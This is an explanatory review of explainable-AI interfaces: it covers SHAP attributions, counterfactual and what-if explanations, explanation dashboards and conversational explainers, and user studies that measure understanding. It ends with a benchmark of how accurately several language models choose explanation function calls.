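# Explanation interfaces for AI systems: dashboards, conversational explainers and the measurement of user understanding

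## What explanation interfaces show their users

An explanation interface is the part of a software system that lets people see why a machine-learning model made a prediction. One common kind is the explanation dashboard, a graphical interface that gathers several explanations of a model into charts, tables and controls. Another is the conversational explainer, which gives explanations in reply to questions that the user picks from a menu or types freely. Both belong to explainable AI (XAI), a field with roots in the expert systems of the 1980s. In their systematic review *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) credit the US defence research agency DARPA with formalising the field in 2017.

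Most models in user studies of these interfaces are small classifiers for tabular data. They take one row of a table, such as a patient's test results or a bank customer's details, and assign it to one of a few classes. Findings about these classifiers may not hold for large language models or image recognition models.

### One rejected application

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications from 0 to 1, and the bank approves any score of 0.70 or more. For simplicity, the model's only inputs, or features, are credit history and income. An applicant with a good credit history and an income of £30,000 scores 0.65, so the bank rejects her.

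A loan applicant wants to know why the bank made its decision and what would have to change for a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, add that people in this position need grounds to contest the decision. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a lending scenario in which the loan officer must judge whether the model's recommendation is justified, and may want to see similar customers whom the bank approved. A developer, by their account, wants to find out where the model is more or less confident to improve it. The same IBM team also built a public web demonstration, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), in which visitors choose to be a data scientist, a loan officer or a bank customer, because different explanation methods serve each best.

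The applicant and the officer need local explanations, which concern one prediction. The developer also needs global explanations, which concern the model's behaviour over many cases. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, went further and matched explanation methods to the questions users ask. Their list includes "why?", "why not?", "what if?", "how to be that?" (what change would give a different prediction), "how to still be this?" (what changes would leave the prediction as it is) and "how?" (the logic of the whole model).

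### Dividing a score among the features

A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each input feature a number for its contribution. Studies of explanation interfaces repeatedly use SHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff fairly among the members of a team. Here the features are the team, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline, the output expected when no feature values are known.

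Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so Lundberg and Lee keep the known features at the applicant's values, let the unknown ones vary as they do in the data, and take the mean output. For the bank's model, this might give four numbers.

| Features known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 |
| Credit history only | 0.80 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.65 |

There are two orders in which to reveal the features. With credit history first, the output climbs from 0.60 to 0.80, a gain of 0.20, and income then pulls it down by 0.15 to 0.65. With income first, the output drops by 0.10 to 0.50, and credit history then lifts it by 0.15. The size of each step depends on the order because the two features interact in the model. SHAP takes the mean over both orders:

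- credit history: (0.20 + 0.15) / 2 = +0.175
- income: (−0.15 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.125

The two attributions sum to +0.05, exactly the gap between the baseline of 0.60 and the applicant's 0.65. For a model with n features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the average output when only the features in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that simply add up one number per feature, this is the only one with three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so as to rely on it more. The price is computation. Each added feature doubles the number of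 sets, so a model with eleven features has 2,048 of them, and software usually approximates.

A chart that ranks features by size puts credit history at the top because it has the larger attribution, even though it counted in the applicant's favour. The attributions also explain only how far her score is above the baseline of 0.60. They don't take into account the cut-off of 0.70, which she misses, so they don't show what she could do to reach it.

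### Changing the input

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the model's prediction. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. They consider the ideal counterfactual to be the smallest change that works, which they call the "closest possible world". They add that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than one, because the smallest change may involve something a person cannot alter. DiCE, a program that several explanation interfaces use, generates a varied set of counterfactuals for this reason.

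In a what-if analysis, the user chooses the change and the model scores the edited case. The applicant might try £35,000, get 0.67, and learn that a modest rise would not be enough. Google's What-If Tool, which Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe in *The What-If Tool*, supports such editing. It also offers a slightly different kind of counterfactual, the most similar case in the data that received the opposite prediction. The tool measures similarity by dividing each numerical difference by that feature's standard deviation, then adding up the differences across all features. The matched case is a real person, who may differ from the applicant in several ways.

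Repeating the what-if edit across a range of incomes, with credit history fixed, traces an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The applicant's curve is at 0.65 for £30,000, reaches 0.70 at £45,000 and keeps rising. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) and drew one for every case in the data. Averaging all the curves produces an older chart, the partial dependence plot, which gives a global explanation of one feature. At £30,000 the bank's plot would be at 0.50, the same as the "income only" figure in the Shapley table, because both average over other people's credit histories. The applicant's curve is 0.15 higher there because her history is better than theirs.

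A partial dependence plot shows an average, which can hide effects that differ between cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one variable raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it just as steeply for the rest. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, as if the variable did not matter, while the curves for individual cases sloped clearly up or down. The What-If Tool also uses "partial dependence plot" for the curve of a single case, and adds "global" when it means the average.

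An example from Wexler and colleagues shows why users may need more than one method. A neural network predicted that a person with $3,411 in capital gains earned less than $50,000 a year. The most similar person with the opposite prediction had no capital gains, which suggests that lower gains raise the score for the higher income class. Yet when the user increased the first person's gains to $20,000, that score rose from 0.336 to 0.991. A curve of the score against capital gains explained both results by showing that, in this model, small gains went with a low score, and both zero gains and large gains went with a higher one.

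### The method and the interface

These are all explanation methods, which determine what the computer works out. Presenting the result to a person is a separate step. Cappuccio and colleagues trace this division to DARPA, whose programme treated generating an explanation and presenting it as two stages. Software can be divided the same way. *X-SYS* (2026), by Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, proposes a design in which one set of services computes explanations and another displays them, so that developers, auditors and domain experts can each have their own interface to the same computations. The applicant's two SHAP values, for example, could appear as a bar chart, a table or a sentence. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) makes this point about SHAP values in general.

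An explanation can fail in its content or its presentation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports that a group of experts who judged explanations of a bank's automated decision generally found them difficult to understand and lacking in information that the law requires. Better presentation might make such explanations easier to understand, but an interface cannot display the missing information if nobody has computed it.

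A fair comparison of interfaces uses the same explanation methods in each. If people learn more from a chat that offers counterfactuals than from a dashboard that offers only SHAP charts, the cause may be the counterfactuals rather than the chat format. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) dealt with this by offering the same five methods in a dashboard and in a chat, both about loan applications.

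| Question the user can put | Method | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| How does one feature affect creditworthiness in general? | Partial dependence plot | Global |
| Which features mattered most for this prediction? | SHAP | Local |
| What is the smallest change that would flip it? | Counterfactual explanation | Local |
| What would the model predict for a different profile? | What-if analysis | Local |
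| Which sequence of steps led to this prediction? | Path through a decision tree | Local |

Two interfaces that use the same explanation method can leave users with different answers. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) tested a chat and a dashboard for the same heart-disease classifier, a small decision tree, with five people who had healthcare backgrounds. In one task, they had to name the feature that contributed most to a given patient's prediction. Using the chat, four of the five named the right feature. Using the dashboard, with a different patient, all five named the feature that ranks highest across all patients. Both interfaces used SHAP values, but the dashboard showed the local (single-patient) and global (all-patient) rankings in adjacent panels, while the chat returned only the local one. The participants clearly confused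 the two rankings on the dashboard, but five people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Holding the explanation method constant across interfaces is hard. Barbu and colleagues state that both interfaces offered SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis, but they don't mention a counterfactual generator when describing the dashboard's tabs, while some participants used the chat to get ranked suggestions for changing a prediction. In one version of He and colleagues' chat, a language model added its own text around the output of the five methods, so those users read content that the dashboard did not contain.

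### Understanding, and how to test for it

Objective understanding is what a user can show they know about a model, scored against the model's actual behaviour. For example, a loan officer who has it could predict that the model will still reject the applicant at £35,000.

Perceived understanding is how well a user says they understand a model, usually on a questionnaire. The same officer might fully agree with the statement "I understand this decision algorithm" and still get that prediction wrong.

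In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) report that users' scores on tests of understanding often disagree with their own ratings of how well they understand, so a study that measures only one cannot be used to infer the other. Researchers can choose from many tests and rating scales, but nearly all of them run their experiments in one of two ways.

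In a between-subjects experiment, each participant sees only one of the versions being compared. About 55% of the studies in Rong and colleagues' review used this design, as did He and colleagues' loan experiment, which randomly assigned its 306 participants to five groups of 61 or 62. One group had no explanations, one had the dashboard, and three had different versions of the chat. Random assignment matters because people differ in patience, knowledge of machine learning and readiness to trust a computer, and it tends to spread those differences evenly across the groups. The balance is only approximate and is better in larger groups, so these experiments need many people. The between-subjects studies in the review usually had at least around 30 participants, and the largest had 1,250.

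About 30% of the studies used a within-subjects design, in which every participant uses every version. Researchers compare each person's result with the chat to the same person's result with the dashboard, so it matters much less that some people are quicker than others. This design needs fewer participants, which helps in research on doctors or engineers, who are hard to recruit. The remaining 15% or so of the studies mixed within- and between-subjects designs.

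The weakness of this design is that participants have already practised the task and learned something about the model by the time they reach the second interface, so that interface may look better merely because it came second. As precautions, Barbu and colleagues wrote matching questions about different patients for the two interfaces, so that nobody could reuse a remembered answer, and varied which interface came first, a step known as counterbalancing. Counterbalancing spreads the benefit of practice over both interfaces without removing it, and with five participants the two orders cannot be used equally often.

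In an earlier study of the same chat system, *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026), three energy specialists answered five questions with each interface, using the dashboard first. They got 14 of 15 answers right (93%) with the dashboard and all 15 with the chat. Practice alone could explain the one-answer difference.

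## How explanation dashboards work and what people learn from them

A dashboard leaves users to find the explanation that answers their question. This suits model builders better than people affected by the predictions. Becker, Schwall and colleagues, who propose a chat-controlled dashboard in *RIXA*, describe several popular dashboards and judge that these mainly serve model builders. Wexler and colleagues first imagined that users of the What-If Tool would include journalists and activists. In testing, they found that users needed to start with a trained model and a data set, so in practice the users were computer science students, data scientists and product managers.

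### From a question to a chart

A typical example is explainerdashboard, an open-source Python library. In a few lines of code, a data scientist gives it a trained model and test cases with known outcomes, and it produces a web page that colleagues can open. The library's *ExplainerTabs* documentation lists the seven tabs on the default page for a classifier and what each contains.

| Tab | What the user can set | What the tab shows |
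|---|---|---|
| Feature importances | The measure of importance | A ranking of the features over all test cases |
| Classification stats | The cut-off score | Counts of right and wrong predictions, and charts of accuracy |
| Individual predictions | One case | The prediction, each feature's SHAP value, and a partial dependence plot |
| What if | One case and new values for its features | The same charts for the edited case |
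| Feature dependence | One feature | That feature's SHAP values across many cases |
| Feature interactions | A pair of features | How the contribution of one depends on the other |
| Decision trees | One case and one tree | The case's path through the tree, for models built from trees |

Suppose the loan officer wants to know why the model rejected the applicant who scored 0.65, and whether a higher income would have helped. She opens the individual predictions tab and selects the applicant's record. The chart starts at the baseline, adds the SHAP values for credit history and income, and ends at 0.65. She then goes to the what-if tab, selects the same record and changes the income to £45,000. The dashboard runs the model again and displays a score of 0.70, just enough for approval.

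An analyst looking for the model's mistakes would instead start by filtering the records. BDB's *Regression Model Explainer*, the documentation of a commercial dashboard with similar tabs, explains how to draw a random record that meets set conditions. For example, asking for a high predicted probability and a negative actual outcome brings up only false positives.

The What-If Tool has three tabs. One is for editing single cases and plotting curves, another compares accuracy between groups of people, and the third summarises the data. The summary offers a clue to the capital-gains puzzle described earlier, because it shows that 90% of the people in that data set had no capital gains. A zero therefore gave the neural network very little information about income.

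Wexler and colleagues also describe a machine-learning researcher who used the tool on a model that was already in service. The researcher loaded 2,000 test cases, edited a few by hand to see how the output changed, and then looked at the curves for single features. One feature's curve was flat in every case. The researcher had expected that feature to matter, so they checked the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model. A user without that expectation could reasonably have concluded that the feature was unimportant.

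### Where users go wrong

The first difficulty is finding the right view. Several of explainerdashboard's tabs are named after methods ("feature dependence", "feature interactions"), so users have to translate their question into the method's terms. Some questions have no tab. The applicant would probably ask for the smallest change that would get her the loan, but none of the seven tabs searches for counterfactuals, so she would have to try out values by hand. Default settings can also mislead users. The classification tab's cut-off starts at 0.5, while the bank's is 0.70, so the tab counts the applicant's 0.65 as an approval until the officer moves the slider.

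Dashboard builders can make the choice easier by showing less. The explainerdashboard library has a simplified single-page version and lets builders decide which charts, toggles and sliders to include. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, in which larger explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. But users can ask fewer questions when builders remove controls.

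Users who reach the right chart can still misread it. By default, the what-if tab orders its SHAP bars by each feature's importance across all cases, so the top bar may not be the longest for the case shown. This could easily cause the confusion between local and global rankings that Barbu and colleagues saw among their five participants.

A less visible problem with partial dependence plots is that the average they show can include combinations of feature values that hardly exist. SLDS-LMU's *Introduction to Partial Dependence Plots (PDP) and Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* gives the example of a person over two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kilos. The training data probably contains no such person, yet the model's prediction for one goes into the average, and readers can't tell this from the plotted line.

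Bar charts of feature importance can also mislead people. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting how a model would classify wines and other cases. Some saw bars that showed how much each feature mattered but not which class it favoured. One decided that a wine was type 1 whenever the vinegar bar was longer than the alcohol bar, and ignored how much vinegar or alcohol the wine contained. That rule is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value. Another student relied on the bars for a while but stopped after finding that they sometimes led to wrong answers.

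Professionals make such mistakes too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two tools, including the SHAP software, to look for common problems in a data set and model. They then surveyed 197 more. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools more than they should have. Since people who build and check models for a living made these errors, a short tutorial is unlikely to protect a loan officer from them.

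Combining views is harder still, because two correct charts can appear to disagree. The feature importances tab offers two rankings. One ranks features by permutation importance, which is how much worse the predictions become when a feature's values are shuffled among the cases. The other ranks them by the average size of their SHAP values. If a model relies heavily on a feature that does nothing for its accuracy, that feature will rank high by SHAP and low by permutation. This difference is useful to someone who knows that permutation importance measures a feature's effect on accuracy and SHAP measures its effect on the model's output, but it looks like an error to anyone else.

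### Interactive and white-box interfaces

Testing whether an explanation interface improves understanding requires a comparison group that sees no explanation. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) included such a group in an online experiment with 199 people, most of whom knew little about algorithms. The experiment used a linear model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept, based on 15 attributes. The researchers trained it on 100 invented student profiles that two of them had labelled by hand.

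The researchers built four interfaces, each either interactive or static and either white-box or black-box. In the interactive versions, people could change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed, while in the static versions they could only browse a fixed set of profiles. The white-box versions had a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and the black-box versions showed only the attributes and the decision. The control group saw a page that listed the attributes.

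Everyone then took a 12-question quiz about the model. Some questions asked for the decision on a given applicant, and others asked which of several changes would help an applicant most. Three questions hid the name of an attribute and asked what would happen if it rose, so people couldn't answer from common sense, for instance by assuming that better grades must help. The averages below come from Cheng and colleagues' regression results.

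| Interface | Quiz score (out of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues' figures show that three of the four interfaces improved quiz scores significantly, although the paper claims this for all four. The static black-box group scored about half a question higher than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

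They also report that interactivity raised scores by about two questions and the white-box chart by about one. The group averages show smaller differences, roughly 1.6 and 0.7. The larger figures come from a regression whose baseline of 4.88 lies between the scores of the control group and the static black-box group, so it seems to have counted the control group as static and black-box. By either calculation, interactivity helped more than the chart did.

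Part of that benefit may come from time, since the interactive groups spent more than twice as long as the control group. It is also unclear how much people learned and how much they looked up. Cheng and colleagues say their time measure includes using the interfaces to answer the quiz, which suggests that people could keep the interface open. If so, someone with an interactive version could have entered a profile from the quiz and read off the decision. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, although the model was linear and far simpler than most models people want explained.

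The white-box chart raised quiz scores without making people feel they understood the model better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's complexity may have made people less confident. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the model, and the researchers found no evidence that the benefit depended on education or technical literacy.

### Does it matter what people already know?

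*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared types of explanation rather than types of interface. Participants saw either no explanation or one of four kinds: the importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to the prediction, similar cases, or a counterfactual. One experiment, with 782 people, was about whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Another, with 561 people, was about whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject than the second.

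Each person worked through 32 cases. For each one, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and made a final choice. They then answered questions about the model. Wang and Yin wanted to know whether an explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right but not when it was wrong.

In the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. In the reoffending task, feature contributions achieved more of them than the other types of explanation did, probably because people who have some idea of how a feature should affect the outcome can compare the explanation with it, much as the researcher with the flat curve did. But prior knowledge complicates the measurement because it can also help people guess the model's output without an explanation. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of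 some attributes for this reason.

### What remains when the explanation is gone

In their main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues distinguished between what people can read from a chart and what they remember afterwards. They recruited 335 people online and gave each person one of three data sets, about personal income, forest cover or wine quality. The models were small, each using five features to sort cases into two classes.

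One group saw feature attributions as coloured bars that pointed towards one class or the other. A second group saw only unsigned importance bars, and a third saw no explanation. People practised on ten cases with feedback. Those who had explanations then predicted the model's output for 18 cases with the bars and 18 without. The whole procedure ran twice. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the model's output. Random guessing would get 50%.

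| Condition during the test | Income | Forest cover | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions on display | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Importance bars on display | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Attributions removed | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Importance bars removed | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Never saw an explanation | 68% | 58% | 61% |

People who saw attributions did much better than those who saw no explanation. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears, because attributions roughly add up to the model's output. Someone can name the predicted class by comparing the total length of the bars on each side, without knowing how the model treats age or education. In the earlier think-aloud sessions, every student who saw attributions worked this way. Importance bars don't show the direction of each feature's effect, so people who saw them had to supply it from memory, and their results were much closer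 to the control group's in two of the three data sets.

Most of the advantage disappeared when the bars were removed. On the forest data, accuracy fell from 95% to 57%, about the same as for people who had never seen an explanation. Of the six comparisons between a group whose bars were removed and the control group, only the one for importance bars on the wine data was statistically significant. Rawshan and colleagues nevertheless write that practice with explanations led to lasting learning.

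People may still have learned something. Five of the six differences favoured those who had practised with explanations. The researchers also assigned only about one person in seven to the control group, which would make roughly 16 people per data set, too few to detect a modest benefit reliably.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used a larger control group in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* and also found no lasting benefit. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of a model. Each group saw either no explanation, importance scores, an ordinary counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of feature values instead of a single value. After this round, participants had to guess what the model would predict for new houses, without seeing a prediction or an explanation. No group's guesses were significantly closer to the model's predictions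 than the control group's.

In the round with explanations, people estimated the true price of each house while looking at the model's prediction. Those shown interval counterfactuals were more accurate than the control group, but those shown importance scores or ordinary counterfactuals were not. The measure was accuracy about house prices, although Röber and colleagues count the improvement as better understanding of the model. People could improve just by staying closer to the model's prediction, since they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. The interval group also chose more often to leave the estimate to the model in a later round.

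The explanations themselves may be at fault if they describe the model inaccurately. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by simulating an AI whose decision rule was known exactly. The 200 participants learned to classify time series (lines that rise and fall over time) with the help of a highlighted region. For one group, the highlight matched the part of the line that determined the class. For the others, it overlapped with that part by 85%, 70% or 55%.

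Participants predicted the AI's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% correctness than with a perfect match, so correctness matters. But even with a perfect match, only some predicted well above chance, although the highlight stayed on display during the test. Like an importance bar, a highlight shows where to look but not which class the evidence favours. Some participants who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the highlights helped.

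These newer results fit the wider literature. In the studies Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to raise people's ratings of their own understanding but had mixed effects on tests of understanding. The review also found that interactivity had positive effects, as Cheng and colleagues did. Rawshan, Röber and their colleagues tested charts that people could look at but not experiment with, so their findings don't rule out that people learn more from a what-if tab.

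Explanations can also do harm by persuading people without informing them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the wrong ones. Researchers who count only how often people agree with a model could mistake this over-reliance for success.

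Most of these experiments tested one kind of chart at a time, so they don't show how people choose and combine views in a full dashboard. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) covered some of this, since ten novices and ten experts used a dashboard to produce and interpret permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP charts. But the study was designed to measure usability and satisfaction, and it had no group without explanations. The loan experiment by He and colleagues had both a complete dashboard and a group without explanations.

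## How conversational explainers turn a question into an answer

A conversational explainer matches a user's question to an explanation method, a step that dashboards leave to the user. Suppose a doctor has the small heart-disease classifier that Barbu and colleagues used, and asks which features mattered most for patient 42. The software has to recognise this as a request for a local feature attribution (the intent) and find the record it concerns (the argument). It then runs SHAP or a similar method on that record and presents the result. If the doctor then asks "and what would change it?", the software also has to work out that "it" means patient 42's prediction.

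Developers have built these steps in three main ways.

| Step | Menu of fixed questions | Trained parser | Language model that calls functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the intent | The user clicks a question | A small language model translates the question into a formal query | A large language model picks from a list of functions |
| Fill in the arguments | The case on the screen, plus dropdown lists and forms | The query specifies the patient or group | The language model writes them into the function call |
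| Run the method | Ordinary code | Ordinary code | Ordinary code |
| Present the result | Fixed text and charts | Templates | Templates, or text by the language model |
| Carry the context forward | The same case stays on the screen | Special commands look up earlier queries | The language model receives earlier turns |

In all three designs, ordinary code computes the explanation. A language model can also write the explanation itself, which creates a different risk.

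### Recognising the question

Menus let a conversational explainer take questions without interpreting language. In the rule-based chat that He et al. built for loan decisions, users pick one of three categories and then a question. They can ask for the most important features without further input because the applicant is already on the screen. For a partial dependence plot, they choose a feature from a dropdown list, and for a what-if analysis, they enter new values. The menu then reappears so they can ask another question.

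Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, also chose preset questions. They reasoned that clicking a question always leads to the right answer, and that a system able to interpret typed questions would have needed about 40,000 example phrases for every new data set. They accepted that preset questions are less flexible. For example, a doctor can't ask for the most important features for women over 60 unless someone has made a button for that question. Users can also click a question that isn't quite the one they mean, and the software can't detect this.

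*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that translates typed questions into a small query language. The language has about two dozen operations, such as filtering the data, changing a feature's value, ranking features and finding counterfactuals. A request for the three most important features for people over 35 becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. The query for patient 42 would have the same form, with a filter that selects one record. Because users can combine these operations, they can ask many questions that nobody listed in advance.

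Slack and colleagues trained a parser, a T5 language model, for each data set to translate users' questions into queries. They wrote 687 templates, each pairing a question with its query and leaving blanks for details such as feature names and values. Software fills in the blanks from the data set, which typically gives 20,000 to 40,000 training pairs. As the parser writes a query, the system sets the probability of any word that would break the query grammar to zero. This ensures that every query will run, but the query may still not match what the user asked.

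To test the parser, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three data sets and paid crowd workers to reword them. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the right query exactly. The best parser got 76.8% right on diabetes data, 66.4% on data about reoffending and 63.5% on German credit data. On the diabetes questions, it was clearly better at handling new wording than new combinations of operations, scoring 84.4% when its training data included the same combination and 51.2% when it did not.

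Larger language models have made this training unnecessary. The Explainability Assistant, a chat system by Barbu and colleagues, sends the language model the user's question and a list of twenty functions, with each function's name, when to use it and what arguments it takes. For the question about patient 42, the language model should reply with `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`, and the system's own code then runs SHAP. Moving to a new data set mostly means editing configuration files. Krjutškov and colleagues moved the same system from predicting a building's energy use to classifying heart disease without retraining the language model.

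Several other recent systems use versions of this design. In Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi's *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a language model selects a predefined explanation method and code runs it. *ECHO Enhancing Conversational Explainable AI through Tool Augmented Language Models* combines several functions into a proposed plan and keeps a person involved.

### Keeping results away from the language model

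In the version that Barbu and colleagues described in October 2026, the language model never receives results such as patient 42's SHAP values, even on later turns. For each question, it returns only the function calls and a short description of what it is about to do. The system then runs the calls on its own server and puts the results into templates that the developers wrote in advance. The doctor sees the description, the calls and the completed template. The earlier version by Krjutškov and colleagues had an option to send summaries of the results to the language model.

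In this design, the language model never receives the SHAP value for blood pressure, so it can't change the number, reverse its sign or attach it to another feature. Patient records and computed results also stay on the hospital's systems, which matters because many language models run on another company's servers.

Barbu and colleagues call the design "Zero-Leakage", which is slightly too strong, because the user's own words still go to the company that runs the language model. If the doctor asks what would happen to a 58-year-old man with a cholesterol level of 290, those details leave the hospital. The templates also don't protect against a wrong function call. If the language model calls a function for patient 24 by mistake, the doctor will get accurate results for the wrong patient. She can notice the error if she reads the list of calls beside the answer.

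The drawback is that nothing in the system can interpret the results for a particular user. The doctor may want to know whether the top feature is much more important than the next one, or how to explain the ranking to the patient, but the template gives her the same ranked table either way. One participant in the user study noticed that the assistant tended to return such tables even when asked for the single most important factor.

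*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) illustrates this problem with a scenario about a 72-year-old woman whose health app flags something for her to discuss with her doctor. When she asks what caused the concern, the app lists how often she reported fatigue, her average blood pressure and a score for taking her medication. The answer is accurate, but it confuses her and she never mentions it to her doctor. Mathur and Desai call such an explanation "conversationally inert". The scenario is a composite, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

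In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let a language model read the function's output and write the answer. They found that the output fully supported 93.6% of answers about a model that classifies sentiment and 91.5% of answers about one that predicts heart rate. A language model larger than the eight-billion-parameter one they used might make fewer unsupported claims, but templates avoid this kind of error altogether.

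### Carrying the context into the next turn

People rarely repeat the patient's number in every question. This is not a problem with a menu, because the same case stays on the screen. One version of the chat by He and colleagues also stores the three features that the user named as most important before seeing the AI's advice, and offers them as shortcuts.

TalkToModel has two commands for using context from earlier queries. One retrieves the last filter and the other retrieves the last operation. If a doctor asks about patient 42 and then asks what the model predicts "for them", the parser should write the command that retrieves the last filter. If that filter refers to an earlier one, the system keeps going back until it finds the original.

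This works only if the parser recognises what the user is referring to. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a user asked TalkToModel what would happen if a patient's glucose was 50, and then asked, "What if it was 105?" The system left glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and predicted diabetes. When the researchers replaced the parser and templates with their language model, the system correctly changed glucose to 105 and predicted no diabetes.

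Thirty laypeople used both the original TalkToModel and the new version to answer questions about the same diabetes classifier. Both versions used the same explanation methods, and some questions required a follow-up. Excluding questions that people said they couldn't answer, they got 59.0% right with the original and 92.1% with the new version. So how a system handles a conversation can matter a great deal even when the explanation methods stay the same. The experiment can't separate the benefit of interpreting questions better from that of wording answers better, because both changed at once.

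In function-calling systems, the language model gets the earlier turns along with the new question. In an example from Krjutškov and colleagues, a user asks to see record 38 and then asks what the prediction is and how to change it. The model should respond with two function calls, one for the prediction and one for counterfactuals, both with 38 as the argument.

In the Zero-Leakage design, the language model receives the user's earlier requests and the function calls, but none of the results. Suppose a doctor learns that blood pressure was the top feature for patient 42 and asks, "What if that were normal?" The language model can identify the patient from the earlier request but can't identify the feature, so the doctor has to name it.

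### How often language models choose the right call

A language model that never receives results also can't use an odd result to detect a wrong call. To find out how reliable the calls are, Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 conversational turns about the heart-disease classifier. They wrote a small set of turns, generated more with Claude Opus 4.7, screened these with GPT-5.5, and then reviewed and corrected them by hand.

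The main measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns on which the chosen functions and all their arguments are correct. There is no partial credit, so answering the question about patient 42 by calling the right function for patient 24 scores zero. The scoring accepts different ways of writing the same thing, such as two names for one feature. On 97 of the turns, the right response is to call no function, for example because the user hasn't said which patient they mean. A program that never called a function would therefore score 0.283.

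The table gives the number of correct turns for each language model, overall and in three of the ten types of situation.

| Language model | All turns (343) | Detail carried over from earlier (38) | Required detail missing (34) | Conflicting context (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 Mixture of Experts | 308 (0.898) | 27 | 31 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 dense | 307 (0.895) | 36 | 31 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 298 (0.869) | 36 | 28 | 2 |
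| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 (0.828) | 28 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 271 (0.790) | 23 | 17 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 247 (0.720) | 24 | 22 | 6 |

The two Gemma models' overall scores differ by one turn, but the models make different mistakes. The Mixture of Experts version tends not to act when a request is ambiguous, so it sometimes fails to act on a clear follow-up. The dense version and Gemini usually go with the most plausible reading, which works well for ordinary follow-ups but badly when the request conflicts with the earlier conversation. Joint goal accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but a wrong guess is more serious for a doctor because it may give her an explanation of another patient's prediction, while an unnecessary clarifying question takes her a few seconds.

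The most worrying failure occurred when the user didn't name a patient. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek sometimes silently filled in patient 0 or patient 1. The template then displayed real results for a patient the user hadn't named, and only the number in the function call revealed the mistake. Neither Gemma model did this. In other cases, a language model listed the available functions when it should have asked which patient the user meant.

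Some models also tried to answer questions about treatment, prognosis or referral, which no function covers. They ran a series of explanation functions for the patient, although the features behind a prediction cannot determine what to do next. Kimi once called a function that did not exist.

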